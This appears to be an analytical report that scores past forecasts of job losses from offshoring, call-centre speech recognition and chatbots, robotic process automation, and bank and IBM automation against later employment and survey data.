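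The loss should have been easier to see in computing. Management-Issues' *US jobs exodus accelerating* reports that Forrester expected 542,000 IT jobs to have moved by 2015, compared with 228,000 by 2007 in Levine's table. The difference of 314,000 is about 11 percent of the 2.8 million computer and mathematical jobs that GAO lists for 2002. Even a loss of that size could be hard to detect in a fast-growing occupation.

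### Forecasts built on companies' plans

Forrester's competitors relied more directly on what executives said they would do. Deloitte surveyed large financial firms about their offshoring plans and extrapolated from the answers that 850,000 American jobs, or 15 percent of the industry, would move offshore. GAO notes that Deloitte estimated the size of the American workforce from the size of the industry in Germany. By April 2005, Deloitte's consulting arm was predicting that outsourcing would lose its "holy grail" status and that many organisations would bring work back in-house.

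In July 2003, after talking with technology suppliers and their customers about their plans, the research firm Gartner projected that offshoring might displace 500,000 American IT jobs by the end of 2004. It started from an industry estimate of 10.3 million IT workers and expected offshoring to displace one in ten IT jobs at technology companies and one in twenty elsewhere.

Gartner's forecast can be scored roughly. Levine quotes the president of the Information Technology Association of America, who said in March 2004 that less than 2 percent of IT jobs had gone offshore. On Gartner's base, that is fewer than 206,000 jobs. Forrester expected the number of offshored computer jobs to grow by about 40 percent during 2004, which would have put the total under 290,000 in December. The magnitude ratio was therefore probably below 0.6. The association had reason to play down the number, since its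 members were sending the work abroad, but the true figure would have to be well over twice its estimate for Gartner to have been right.

Executives may have described their plans to Gartner honestly and still misled it, because moving work can take longer than eighteen months. The companies with plans were also unrepresentative, so anyone who generalised from the keenest ones would have forecast too much offshoring. Levine cites Forrester's finding that most American companies neither sent jobs overseas nor intended to. Forrester counted only 5 percent of the thousand largest as full users of offshoring, and expected most of the growth to come from companies that had tried only small projects.

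The Hackett Group, a consultancy that compares the back offices of large companies, made a later forecast from its own client data. *Offshoring Will Drain Another 450K Tech Jobs by 2014* (Sears, 2010) reports that Hackett counted 2.8 million business-support jobs eliminated since 2000 and expected another million to disappear by 2014, including about 450,000 IT jobs in the United States, Europe and Canada. Hackett based the work on 3,800 American and European companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue.

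"Eliminated" is broader than "offshored". A company can eliminate a payroll job by moving it to Manila, by buying better software, or by merging with a company that has its own payroll department. Hackett's title, "Offshoring Driving a Jobless Recovery", names only the first cause. To check the forecast, someone would have to repeat the benchmark on the same companies and find out why each job went, and only Hackett had the data.

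Hackett's count is still useful to compare with Forrester's forecast that 1.7 million American jobs would move abroad by 2010. If about three-fifths of Hackett's 2.8 million were American jobs that had gone abroad, large companies alone would have reached Forrester's figure. That is possible, but the published total doesn't show how many of the jobs were American or how many had moved abroad.

Companies' plans for their own staff should be more reliable. Forrester reported in May 2004 that IBM and Accenture together planned to add close to 9,000 jobs in India by the end of 2005. Even this figure is hard to score because it combines two companies, gives no starting headcount, and comes secondhand from a research firm. It also doesn't measure how many American jobs the companies intended to cut, since an employer can hire in India to serve Indian customers or to expand, without moving anyone's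 job.

### The scores

Forrester's short-term forecasts can be scored only against another private estimate. If Goldman Sachs was right that 400,000 service jobs had moved by 2004, Forrester's original forecast of 588,000 by the end of 2005 was about 70 percent fulfilled with at least a year to go, so it may have been close or even too low. The revised forecast of 830,000 was about half fulfilled. Both forecasts cover the same jobs and date, so together they should count as one when the results are pooled.

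The long-term forecasts of Forrester and Hackett have no reliable score. Neither firm predicted mass unemployment, so it would be unfair to treat the forecasts as failures because it never happened. They also differ from open forecasts such as Lyft's, because the events they predicted may have happened without anyone measuring them. They should stay in the list as unscored so that readers can see how much of the offshoring record is missing.

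| Forecast | Kind of claim | Evidence about the outcome | Magnitude ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2003: 500,000 US IT jobs displaced by end of 2004 | Workforce | Industry estimate of under 206,000 in March 2004 | Probably below 0.6 |
| Forrester, 2002: 588,000 US service jobs moved by end of 2005 | Workforce | Goldman Sachs estimate of 400,000 by 2004 | At least 0.7, if that estimate is right |
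| Forrester, 2004: 830,000 by the same date | Workforce | The same estimate | About 0.5 or more |
| Forrester, 2002: 3.3 million by 2015 | Workforce | No count exists | Unscored |
| Hackett, 2010: one million more business-support jobs gone by 2014 | Workforce | No independent count | Unscored |
| Blinder, 2007: 22 to 29 percent of US jobs possible to offshore within a decade or two | Capability | Remote work grew most in the jobs he ranked highest | None; the period runs to 2027 |

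## Call-centre automation forecasts, from telephone menus to chatbots

Automation forecasts for telephone work are easier to check than offshoring forecasts, because unions and statisticians have counted the people who answer calls. In March 1992 AT&T, the largest long-distance telephone company in the United States, announced that a speech-recognition system would replace 3,000 to 6,000 of its operators by December 1994. The system could place collect calls, which the recipient pays for. In May 1992 the Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology* reported that the company had 18,000 operators, so AT&T expected to replace between a sixth and a third of them. The Los Angeles Times headline, *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators*, gave only the upper end.

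The Los Angeles Times reported that AT&T would close 21 of its 31 operator offices, while Tech Monitor reported that it would close 31 offices in 21 states. One of them presumably swapped the numbers. Both reported the same forecast and the same severance terms, which went up to 104 weeks' pay.

### How the machine handled a collect call

The caller dialled 0 and then the number, so the machine never had to recognise a spoken telephone number. A recorded voice asked what kind of call it was, and the software listened for one of five answers: collect, calling card, person-to-person, third-number billing, or "operator". If the caller said "collect", the machine asked for the caller's name and recorded it. It then rang the other number, announced a collect call, played the recording and asked whether the person would accept the charges. If the person said yes, the machine connected the call;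 if not, it told the caller and hung up.

This design avoided most of what made speech recognition hard. Names are difficult to recognise because there are so many of them, but the machine only had to play the name back. It also didn't have to handle every call, since a caller who said "operator", or made a sound the computer did not understand, was connected to a person.

Recognising even five answers was difficult at first. Wilpon (1994), in *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications*, an account from inside AT&T, explains that about 20 percent of the replies in the company's 1985 trials contained something besides the expected word, such as background noise or a full sentence like "I want to make a collect call please". Most recognisers were designed for input containing only words from their list. In 1990 AT&T developed wordspotting, which picks the key word out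 of a longer sentence. In later field trials the system completed about 95 percent of the calls that were candidates for automation.

Speech recognition quickly became impractical when the task was slightly harder. In *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications* (1997), Rabiner, of AT&T's laboratories, warned against building a system to recognise spoken credit card numbers until it misheard fewer than one digit in 200. An error in any of a card's 16 digits spoils the whole number, so even at that rate about 8 percent of callers would have to start again (1 − 0.995¹⁶ ≈ 0.08), and people who slurred their speech would fare much worse.

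AT&T's choice of task also avoided a well-known objection. In 1969 the engineer John Pierce had argued that speech recognition was futile because understanding speech was too difficult for any machine. Wilpon conceded that Pierce was still right in 1994, in that machines could not transcribe natural speech as well as a trained stenographer. But Pierce had missed that a machine with a tiny vocabulary could be useful, and could replace people, long before anyone solved the general problem.

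### The objections

The Communications Workers of America (CWA), the largest union at AT&T, argued that callers would lose help in emergencies, citing operators in Indiana and California who had given first-aid instructions to parents of choking babies. Gerald Hines, who ran AT&T's operator services, replied that people in a crisis were far more likely to dial 911 or a local operator, and that dialling 00 would still reach a person. The union's president, Morton Bahr, also accused AT&T of announcing the system before it had finished testing it, as a scare tactic just before contract negotiations. If that was the motive, AT&T had a reason to exaggerate the number of jobs at risk.

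Others doubted that the public would cooperate. AT&T said at least four in five customers in its tests had rated the system good or excellent, but Lauren Weinstein, a telecommunications consultant, told the Los Angeles Times that tests were "limited situations" and that real callers would get confused. Someone might answer "I don't know", and the machine would register "no" and hang up.

### How many operators went

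AT&T expected to finish installing the system nationwide by early 1994 and seems to have been about on time. Wilpon estimated that by the end of 1993 the system would be automating more than a billion calls a year. He put the economic impact of automating operator services at well over $100 million a year. Spread over 3,000 to 6,000 jobs, $100 million comes to between $17,000 and $33,000 a job, which is compatible with AT&T's forecast, though the figure may include savings at other telephone companies.

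No count of AT&T's operators at the end of 1994 is readily available. The nearest figures are in the union CWA's *Operators Still a Human Voice in Changing Telecom World*, which reports that AT&T had more than 26,000 operators in 1986 and about 2,000 by the early 2000s. Together with the 18,000 operators AT&T had in 1992, these figures suggest the forecast was about right. If the number fell evenly over the ten years or so after 1992, AT&T had lost about 4,400 operators by December 1994, close to the middle of the forecast's range.

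The same figures make it harder to credit speech recognition with the whole loss. AT&T had lost about 8,000 operators in the six years before the announcement. At that pace, it would have lost another 3,700 by the deadline without any new system, which is also within the forecast range. AT&T may have extended an existing trend and attributed it to the new technology, although the new system may also have been what kept the trend going.

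The number of unionised operators also fell across the whole industry. CWA's *National Operator Conference Takes on Challenges of Change* reports 110,000 before the break-up of the Bell telephone monopoly in 1984, 43,755 in December 1994 and 24,314 in October 2000. The last fall, of 44 percent in under six years, came after AT&T's deadline. Some of these jobs still existed at non-union contractors. Cingular Wireless, for instance, later agreed to bring back 750 from one such company.

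AT&T's forecast only covered the period up to 1994. As an estimate of the eventual job losses, "up to a third" was far too low, since nearly nine in ten of the 1992 jobs were gone about a decade later.

The union's own forecast did worse, though it was too vague to score precisely. In October 1998 its executive vice president, Larry Cohen, told operators that theirs was "not a job that is becoming extinct", and cited 5,000 people giving out numbers to mobile phone users, according to CWA. People who oppose automation also have a stake in what they predict.

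### From collect calls to customer service

Customer service involves much more than placing collect calls, and a list of five answers can't cover it. The limits of speech menus were plain by 2005. CIO Insight's *Weak Speech Recognition Leaves Customers Cold* (2005) describes a call to Julie, the automated agent of the American passenger railway Amtrak. The system misrecognized "New York" as Newark and "Manhattan" as Meriden, Connecticut, then transferred the caller to a person.

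Companies kept automating calls because machines were cheaper than staff. CIO Insight cites a Forrester estimate of 20 cents a minute for automated calls and $7 a minute for live help. The second figure equals $420 an hour, so it may have been the cost of a whole call, but the difference was large either way. Yet sales of speech-recognition systems fell from $140 million in 2000 to $117 million in 2004, partly because customers with complicated requests had moved to the web. Forecasters who expected machines to take over routine enquiries were partly right, but many had expected phone systems, rather than websites, to do it.

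Gartner made the most widely repeated forecast of this period. It predicted that by 2020 customers would manage 85 percent of their relationships with a company "without interacting with a human", as quoted in Digital Leadership Associates' *Do you think we will ever manage our B2B relationships*. Bailey found a marketing firm still repeating the claim and traced it to a brochure for a Gartner event in 2011. The brochure gives no method, and it is unclear what 85 percent of a relationship means.

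The most natural test of the forecast is Gartner's own survey of more than 6,000 customers (Gartner, 2020). Only 13 percent had resolved their issue entirely through self-service, and the rest had dealt with a service representative at some point. By this measure, the forecast has a magnitude ratio of 0.15.

A defender of the forecast could count every interaction, including routine ones. If a bank's customer checks her balance in an app 50 times in a year and telephones once about a stolen card, she has managed 98 percent of her dealings with the bank without a human. By that count Gartner may have been right, or even too cautious. In the survey, though, she would probably be asked about the stolen card and recorded as having needed a person. The strict reading is closer to what most people would have understood, since the claim circulated among customer-service managers as a forecast about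 their own work.

Gartner's second forecast was more precise. Gartner (2015) estimated that nearly 60 percent of customer service interactions had needed a human agent in 2014 and predicted that only a third would by 2017. It expected self-service, online communities, alerts and mobile devices to cause the drop within 24 months.

The 13 percent from 2020 does not show that this forecast also failed, because that figure measures issues resolved by self-service, whereas the forecast was about interactions. A customer with a faulty router might search the supplier's website, try its chatbot and then telephone. Only one of those three interactions would need a human, the share Gartner predicted, but self-service would not have resolved the issue. Without a count of interactions for 2017, the forecast cannot be scored reliably.

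The surveys show slow progress on full resolution, the measure that matters most to customers. Gartner (2024) reported that in a December 2023 survey, 73 percent of customers used self-service at some point, but only 14 percent of issues were fully resolved there. Even for issues that customers called "very simple", the share was 36 percent. The overall rate had barely changed since 2020, although companies had kept investing. The survey took place only a year after ChatGPT's release, so it provides little evidence about chatbots built on large language models.

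### What happened to the jobs

The number of customer service representatives in the United States rose during the period covered by Gartner's 85 percent forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* lists 2,212,820, and the bureau's figure for May 2020 is 2,833,250, an increase of 28 percent. In business support services, the industry that includes call-centre contractors, the number rose 57 percent, from 195,620 to 307,110. American companies were also sending some of this work abroad during those years, so the domestic figures understate the growth in demand for agents.

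The number has since begun to fall, from 2,814,000 jobs in 2024 to 2,666,000 in 2025, a drop of about 5 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, updated in August 2026, gives the 2025 figure and projects a further 5 percent fall by 2035, especially in retail, as employers automate more of the work. The equivalent 2024 figure is from WageDex's *Career Outlook*, a website that republishes official data.

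The earlier edition of the same projections forecast a fall of 5.5 percent, or about 155,000 jobs, from 2024 to 2034. If the two counts are comparable, nearly all of that fall came in the first year. Successive editions can differ for statistical reasons, and one year's change could partly reverse. The projection isn't due until 2034, but official forecasters may turn out to have underestimated automation, after a decade in which Gartner overestimated it.

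### Contacts handled and jobs removed

Gartner forecast the share of customer contacts that would be automated, and a high share would not by itself have meant fewer jobs. Automated contacts and job losses are easy to confuse, and vendors have little reason to point out the difference.

Suppose a call centre receives 100,000 contacts a month, each taking an agent six minutes on average. That is 10,000 hours of work, enough to occupy 100 agents who each spend 100 hours a month with customers. The company then installs a chatbot that takes 60 percent of the contacts.

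- The chatbot gets the easy contacts, which used to take an agent three minutes each. It therefore saves 3,000 hours, and the centre needs 70 agents.
- One in five of the chatbot's customers gives up and contacts an agent anyway. The saving falls to 2,400 hours, and the centre needs 76 agents.
- The total number of contacts grows by 10 percent because the company has more customers, or because asking for help has become easier. The centre needs 84 agents.

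The chatbot handles 60 percent of contacts at the start of the conversation, but the company has removed only 16 percent of the jobs. In general:

share of jobs removed = 1 − (1 + g) × (1 − s × t × (1 − r))

Here *s* is the share of contacts the machine takes, *t* is the usual length of those contacts divided by the average length of all contacts, *r* is the share of the machine's contacts that come back to an agent, and *g* is the growth in total contacts. The example uses *s* = 0.6, *t* = 0.5, *r* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.1. If contacts grew by 32 percent instead of 10, the centre would need all 100 agents again.

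The values are invented, but real chatbots have also done better with easy contacts. BizTechReports' *Only 8% of Customers Used a Chatbot* describes a Gartner survey of 497 customers from the winter of 2022 to 2023. Among customers who used a chatbot at some stage, 58 percent of those making a return or cancellation had their issue resolved, compared with 17 percent of those disputing a bill. Billing disputes probably take agents longer than returns, so the chatbots probably left agents with the more expensive contacts.

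Growth in contacts can matter even more. In 1981 the Japanese telephone company NTT introduced Anser, which let bank customers hear their balance by speaking digits and a few commands. Wilpon reports that by the early 1990s it was handling more than 360 million calls a year for over 600 banks, and describes it as a way to offer a new service without hiring large numbers of people. Many of those customers would presumably never have telephoned a clerk, so it would be a mistake to convert 360 million calls into a number of jobs lost.

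If a better system also took the long, difficult contacts, *t* would rise above 1, and the share of jobs removed could exceed the share of contacts handled. Jobs would disappear faster still at a company where the number of contacts was falling, as they did for AT&T's operators. The slow effect of past chatbots on employment is therefore weak evidence of how many jobs would be lost to a system that can settle billing disputes.

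### The Tata chief's one-year forecast

The boldest recent forecast came from K Krithivasan, chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian IT company. *AI could kill call centres, says boss of Tata IT business* (Financial Times, April 2024) reported him as saying that AI would leave "minimal" need for call centres in as little as a year. He added that his company had not yet seen any reduction in jobs.

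He was more cautious in the longer quotation in CX Today's *AI Will Make Call Centers Obsolete, Predicts Tata Consultancy Services Head*. There he said that "in an ideal phase" there should be very few call centres taking incoming calls, because the technology should be able to predict why a customer would call. That quotation doesn't include the one-year date, and "as soon as a year" is only an earliest date. But most readers would have concluded that call centres were about to collapse, so it seems fair to score the forecast at one year and note the hedge.

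The forecast did not come true by April 2025. The United States still had about 2.7 million customer service representatives that year, and in August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics said many of them worked in call centres. These figures exclude India and the Philippines, the countries the Financial Times had singled out, but American companies would hardly have kept so many agents in the United States if the technology had made them almost unnecessary. By early December 2026 the slip ratio was at least 2.6. If "minimal" means a cut of 90 percent, the fall of about 5 percent in the number of American representatives between 2024 and 2025 gives a magnitude ratio of about 0.06.

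Krithivasan later sounded much less alarming. According to Storyboard18's *TCS CEO K Krithivasan says AI will reshape jobs*, he told the Financial Times that AI would change the nature of outsourcing work but that he did not expect it to disrupt the $300 billion industry. His company sells AI services and depends on outsourcing, so it stood to gain from either message. The later remark doesn't strictly conflict with the earlier one, since outsourcing includes much more than call centres, and it doesn't change the 2024 score.

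### The scores

AT&T's two forecasts count as one in the pooled results because replacing operators depended on installing the system.

| Forecast | Kind of claim | Evidence about the outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1992: speech system installed nationwide by early 1994 | Launch | Wilpon's estimate of over a billion automated calls a year by the end of 1993 | Slip ratio probably about 1 |
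| AT&T, 1992: system replaces 3,000 to 6,000 operators by December 1994 | Workforce | Roughly 4,400 fewer operators, estimated from union counts and including all causes | Magnitude ratio probably about 1 |
| Gartner, 2011: customers manage 85 percent of the relationship without a human by 2020 | Adoption | 13 percent of customers resolved their issue wholly in self-service in 2020 | Magnitude ratio 0.15 on the strict reading |
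| Gartner, 2015: only a third of interactions need a human by 2017 | Adoption | No comparable count of interactions | Unscored |
| Tata Consultancy Services, 2024: "minimal" need for call centres in as soon as a year | Workforce | About 2.7 million US customer service representatives in 2025 | Slip ratio at least 2.6; magnitude ratio about 0.06 |

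## Robotic process automation and back-office job forecasts

Vendors aimed robotic process automation (RPA) at office work that customers never see, such as paying suppliers and updating staff records. Deloitte surveyed executives about their RPA plans almost every year from 2015, so the plans in each survey can be checked against later ones. Over the same period, the heads of large banks and of IBM estimated how many back-office jobs automation would replace.

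### How a robot copies an invoice

Vendors call each RPA program a "robot". Suppose a supplier emails an invoice as a PDF, and the accounting system has no connection to the mailbox. The robot copies the details across in these steps:

1. It opens the email and saves the attachment.
2. It reads the supplier's name, the invoice number and the total from the places on the page where its developer told it to look.
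3. It logs into the accounting system, opens the form for new invoices and pastes each value into its box.
4. It follows a rule, such as sending any invoice over €5,000 to a manager and approving the rest.
5. It moves the email to a folder for finished work.

Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?*, the report on its 2017 survey, lists nearly all of these actions among the things RPA can do. RPA appeals to companies because the robot uses the same screens as the clerk, so they don't have to rebuild either program and installation can be very quick. In spring 2020 the Police Service of Northern Ireland let the public report breaches of lockdown online, but each report arrived as a PDF that staff had to retype into another system. The police received 2,300 reports in the first weekend. They had a robot working within seven days, according to Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence*, the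 report on its 2020 survey.

The same design makes the robot fragile. If a software update moves the "Approve" button, or a supplier puts the total in a different corner, the robot may stop or copy the wrong number. A rule change can be worse because nothing on the screen looks different. If the finance director lowers the approval limit to €2,000, a clerk can read the memo and apply the new limit, but the robot will keep approving €4,000 invoices until somebody reprograms it.

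Developers have to teach robots "at the keystroke level", as Deloitte put it, and many companies found that their offices did not follow their own written procedures. If the Madrid office enters invoices differently from the Leeds office, the company has to either build two robots or get both offices to use the same procedure. Legal IT Insider's *Deloitte RPA report admits surprise at lack of vision and IT readiness* quotes Deloitte's 2018 finding that a robot of medium complexity took 4 to 24 weeks to install, and that the slowest projects were not worth the money. A robot therefore saves money only if its task is frequent and stable.

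### Deloitte's forecasts of adoption

In September 2017, 53 percent of the 424 executives in Deloitte's survey said their organisations had started with RPA, and another 19 percent planned to start within two years, so Deloitte expected 72 percent to have started by September 2019. It added that RPA would be nearly universal within five years if adoption continued at its current level.

The 53 percent described as having "started" included 30 percent who had only investigated RPA or built a trial version to test its value. Only 23 percent had reached a pilot or gone further, compared with 22 percent in 2016, and 3 percent had 50 or more robots.

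The later surveys gave these results:

| Survey | Respondents | Had started | More than 50 robots or automations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 424 | 53% | 3% |
| 2018 | 530 | 67% or 31%, depending on the measure | 4% |
| 2019 | 523 | 58% | 8% |
| 2020 | 441 | 73% | 13% |
| 2021–22 | 479 | About 71%, inferred from the charts | About 8% |

The 2018 figures show how much the wording matters. Legal IT Insider reports that 67 percent had begun to implement an RPA strategy, but Deloitte's *The robots are waiting* reports that only 27 percent were piloting or implementing RPA and another 4 percent had more than 50 robots, for a total of 31 percent. Evidently, some companies that had begun to implement a strategy were not yet using any robots.

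Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence* summarizes a survey from May 2019, four months before the two-year forecast fell due. It puts the share that had started at 58 percent, compared with the forecast 72 percent, which gives a magnitude ratio of 0.81. This ratio makes the forecast look better than it was, because 53 percent had already started when Deloitte made the forecast. If no others had started, the ratio would still have been 0.74. Deloitte expected an increase of 19 percentage points, but the actual increase was 5, so the magnitude ratio for the increase is only 0.26.

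The delay was modest, at least on a broad definition of automation. The share had reached 73 percent by mid-2020, about 2.8 years after a forecast that looked two years ahead, so the slip ratio is at most about 1.4. The 2020 report gives the 2019 share as 48 percent, which would make the rise since then look larger. The correct figure is probably 58 percent, because Deloitte's later charts use 302 respondents for 2019, out of the 523 it surveyed.

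### The 73 percent and the 78 percent

The 2020 report also says that 78 percent of respondents had already implemented RPA. This is higher than the 73 percent that had begun to use automation of some kind because the two percentages have different denominators. The 73 percent is 320 of all 441 respondents, while the 78 percent is a share of those 320. About 250 organisations, or 57 percent of the whole sample, were therefore using RPA.

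The 2017 forecast was about RPA, so 57 percent is arguably the fairer figure to test it against. By that measure, the forecast had still not come true in mid-2020, and the slip ratio is at least 1.4. This measure is a little harsh, because a company that had only investigated RPA counted as having started in 2017 but would not count as a user in 2020.

In 2017 Deloitte asked about RPA and counted robots, but by 2019 it was asking about "intelligent automation" and counting automations, which could include machine learning and software that processes ordinary language, according to Deloitte's *Number of organisations scaling automation doubles in 2019* (2019). A company that had never bought an RPA robot could therefore count towards fulfilling a forecast about RPA.

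Deloitte's five-year forecast came due in September 2022. The 2021–22 edition of Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence*, the survey nearest that date, reports that 74 percent were implementing RPA. Its main charts cover 341 of the 479 respondents. If those were again the ones that had started with automation, 71 percent of the whole sample had started and about 53 percent were using RPA. If "near-universal" means 90 percent, the magnitude ratio is about 0.8 for any automation and 0.6 for RPA.

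Deloitte seems to have reached the five-year forecast by extending a straight line. A rise from 53 to 72 percent in two years is 9.5 points a year, and five years at that rate, starting from 53 percent, gives just over 100 percent. But the keenest companies tend to buy first, and the rest often have fewer suitable tasks or less money. Deloitte did make the forecast conditional on the trend continuing, but that doesn't excuse it, because almost any projection would be safe with that condition.

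The 2020 survey contained a new forecast. Among automating organisations, 78 percent already used RPA and another 16 percent planned to add it within three years, which would have brought the total to 94 percent by 2023. In the next survey, the figure was 74 percent. The three years had not yet ended, but RPA use had apparently fallen slightly, whereas the plans implied a rise of about five points a year.

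Plans for other technologies had mixed results. In 2020, 51 percent of respondents had software that turns scanned documents into text and 30 percent planned to get it, but in the next survey only 50 percent had it. In 2020, 24 percent had tools that let staff build simple automations with little code, and 29 percent planned to get them. By the next survey 40 percent had them, so adoption was roughly on schedule. Executives' plans were somewhat informative, but it would have been hard to tell in 2020 which ones were reliable.

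### Why the surveys are hard to compare

Deloitte did not follow the same companies from year to year, so its 2019 survey might not show whether companies that planned to start in 2017 did so on time.

The regional mix of respondents also changed. The Americas supplied 21 percent of respondents in 2020 and 47 percent in 2021–22, while the share from Europe and Africa fell from 67 to 48 percent. That change could explain all of the apparent fall in RPA use. It could also explain all of the fall in the share of respondents with more than 50 automations, from 13 percent in 2020 to about 8 percent in 2021–22. The 8 percent is an inference, because Deloitte said only that the share was double the 2018 figure of 4 percent.

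Selection bias probably makes every figure too high for business in general. People who care about automation are more likely to answer a survey about it, and one in five respondents in 2020 was a head of automation, a job few companies would create before they had started automating. Deloitte sells RPA installation, but it openly expressed disappointment at how slowly clients expanded their use of RPA.

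These problems make the scores less precise. A difference between 71 and 73 percent isn't meaningful, but sampling can't explain the gap between the 3 percent with 50 robots and the 53 percent that had "started".

### Starting and scaling

Deloitte called an organisation "scaling" once it had more than 50 robots, and later more than 50 automations. The share of respondents at that level rose from 3 percent in 2017 to 13 percent in 2020. Most were still below the threshold in 2020, so someone who heard in 2017 that nearly every company would soon use RPA might have overestimated how widely each company would use it.

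Counting robots is a crude way to measure the work they do. Deloitte describes a bank where about 150 well-designed robots did the work of at least 400 people, and a competitor that needed about 500 robots to do the same amount of work. By robot count, the less efficient bank would look more than three times as automated. The number of hours of work removed would be a better measure, but many companies did not know that number. In 2020, 58 percent of organisations past the pilot stage had not calculated how many of their workers' jobs had changed.

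Executives in every survey from 2018 said the main obstacle was process fragmentation, meaning that departments handle parts of the same job in different ways and pass it between them. This fits the way robots work, because a robot needs separate instructions for each variation. According to PYMNTS, the Hackett Group found in 2018 that companies also struggled to choose suitable tasks, and described a "greater-than-expected learning curve".

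Companies were sometimes too cautious about the benefits, though. In 2019 executives expected automation to cut costs by an average of 22 percent in the areas where they used it. By 2021–22, organisations past the pilot stage reported an average cut of 32 percent, about 1.5 times the forecast. The comparison is biased in the technology's favour, because companies whose pilots failed were no longer in the group reporting results, and over half of respondents had not calculated their savings. Even so, it is evidence that not every corporate forecast about RPA was too optimistic.

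Companies' forecasts of how fast the software would pay for itself were too optimistic in 2017 and too pessimistic in 2019. In 2017, companies running pilots expected to recover their money in 9.3 months, but those that had moved beyond pilots had needed 11.5. In 2019, companies running pilots expected to need 15 months, while those with more than 50 automations reported nine. The companies with more than 50 automations may simply have had the best opportunities.

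Sales forecasts for the software need to be judged separately from forecasts of its use, because revenue also depends on prices. The 2020 report repeated a forecast that the market served by vendors such as UiPath and Blue Prism would grow by 40.6 percent a year, to $25.66 billion by 2027. That implies sales of roughly $2.4 billion in 2020 and an elevenfold increase in seven years. It is too early to score the forecast, which runs to the end of 2027.

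### The banks' job forecasts

Bank chiefs made bolder statements about jobs, but few of these forecasts can be scored. In September 2017 someone at a conference asked John Cryan, then chief executive of Deutsche Bank, whether robots would take as many as half of its nearly 100,000 jobs. finews.asia's *John Cryan* reports that he guessed it might be something like that, then said he didn't know, and settled on "some big number definitely". Two months later he said that the bank employed 97,000 people and that most of its big rivals employed about half as many, according to DW's *Deutsche Bank boss hints at job losses* (2017). He gave no date on either occasion, so the forecast does not meet the inclusion rules.

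Later coverage made Cryan's remark sound firmer. By 2018 the Financial Times was referring to his "claim" that technology could replace up to half of the workforce, though the person questioning him had supplied the number.

The missing date matters because Deutsche Bank's headcount fell and then partly recovered. The bank had 97,535 full-time equivalent staff at the end of 2017, according to its *Annual Report 2017* (2018). That number had fallen 15 percent to 82,969 by the end of 2021 but was back up to about 90,130 by the end of 2023, according to Trading Economics' *Deutsche Bank*. Cryan's magnitude ratio would be 0.3 if he meant that half the jobs would go by 2021, and 0.15 if he meant by 2023.

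Neither number would measure automation. The bank announced a restructuring in July 2019 that cost €7.4 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Deutsche Bank Sees Biggest Annual Profit In A Decade*. That could explain much of the fall in staff. Headcount rose by 1,961 in 2022, but the bank brought 1,806 external roles in-house that year, according to Deutsche Bank's *Non Financial Report*. That could account for nearly all of the increase without any growth in the amount of work. The bank also said it had been replacing people who left its operations centres, which is more informative than the total because it suggests that robots had not made those jobs unnecessary.

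Vikram Pandit, who ran Citigroup until 2012, said about 30 percent of banking jobs could disappear within five years, by September 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Citi CEO Says 30% of Bank Jobs at Risk From Technology* (2017). Fortune's *The Former Head of Citigroup Says 30% of Bank Jobs Will Be* (2017) put this at 770,000 jobs in the United States and nearly a million in Europe. Business Insider's *FORMER CITI CEO* noted that Citigroup itself had forecast the same percentage in March 2016, but over ten years.

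Pandit's forecast can't be scored reliably without a count of the same group of bank jobs in 2017 and 2022, but the available evidence counts against it. Deutsche Bank, which was under more pressure to cut than most banks, had 13 percent fewer staff at the end of 2022 than at the end of 2017. For the whole industry to have lost 30 percent, other banks would have had to cut more than twice as deeply. The deadline for Citigroup's slower version of the forecast passed in March 2026, and that version can't be scored reliably for the same reason.

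In 2018 Jamie Forese, then president of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that Citi's investment bank had 20,000 operational roles and asked, "Over the next five years could you make it 10,000?" The Irish Times' *Citi issues stark warning on automation of bank jobs*, which reprinted the article, turned his question into a statement that Citi would shed up to half of the staff. In the same set of interviews, Samir Assaf of HSBC thought technology might replace only another 5 to 10 percent of investment bank staff over five years.

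The five-year forecast period ended in mid-2023. By then, Citi's total workforce had held steady at about 240,000 for several quarters because the bank was hiring technology staff, according to Banking Dive. It had added 8,000 people to its modernisation programme alone (Tech Newsday, *Citigroup expands workforce with 8,000 technologists*, 2023). In June 2023, Citi's finance chief was still describing job cuts through automation as yet to come (Swezey, *Citi touts tech investments to cut headcount*, 2023).

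This makes a halving look unlikely but does not rule it out. Losing 10,000 operations staff would have reduced Citi's total by about 4 percent, and hiring 10,000 programmers would have offset the loss. Forese had also said the bank would recruit in areas such as sales and research. The forecast can't be scored without a separate count of the 20,000 roles.

A falling headcount can also mislead. In January 2024 Citi announced 20,000 job cuts but expected its headcount to fall by 60,000, to 180,000 by the end of 2026, according to Fortune (2024). Headcount also drops when a bank sells a division or floats it on the stock market, even if everyone in it keeps their job. In January 2026 Citi said that automation and AI were speeding up the cuts, according to Fortune (2026). Testing that explanation would require knowing which tasks the software had taken over and whether Citi would have cut the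 jobs anyway.

### IBM's 7,800 jobs

On 1 May 2023 Arvind Krishna, chief executive of IBM, said he "could easily see" AI and automation replacing 30 percent of about 26,000 back-office roles over five years. Ford (2023), in *IBM's CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*, calculated that this would mean about 7,800 jobs. The five years end in May 2028. This is the clearest of the executives' job forecasts, with a named group of roles, a percentage and a period. Krishna can partly make it come true by not refilling jobs when people leave. He also sells AI to other companies, which might want to see IBM using it first.

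Krishna expected routine tasks such as writing employment verification letters to become fully automated. That prediction about capability seems to be holding up. *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* (Shibu, 2025) reports that IBM's AskHR program was handling 94 percent of routine human resources tasks by May 2025. Yet Krishna said then that AI had taken over the work of only a few hundred human resources staff. Slashdot's *IBM CEO Says AI Has Replaced Hundreds of Workers* gives the number as "a couple hundred", while Shibu gives it as "several hundred".

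Even 500 jobs would be only 6 percent of the 7,800 after two of the five years. That is a weak start, but the figure excludes any jobs replaced in finance, purchasing and other back-office departments. Adoption could also speed up, since the AI agents available to IBM in late 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023.

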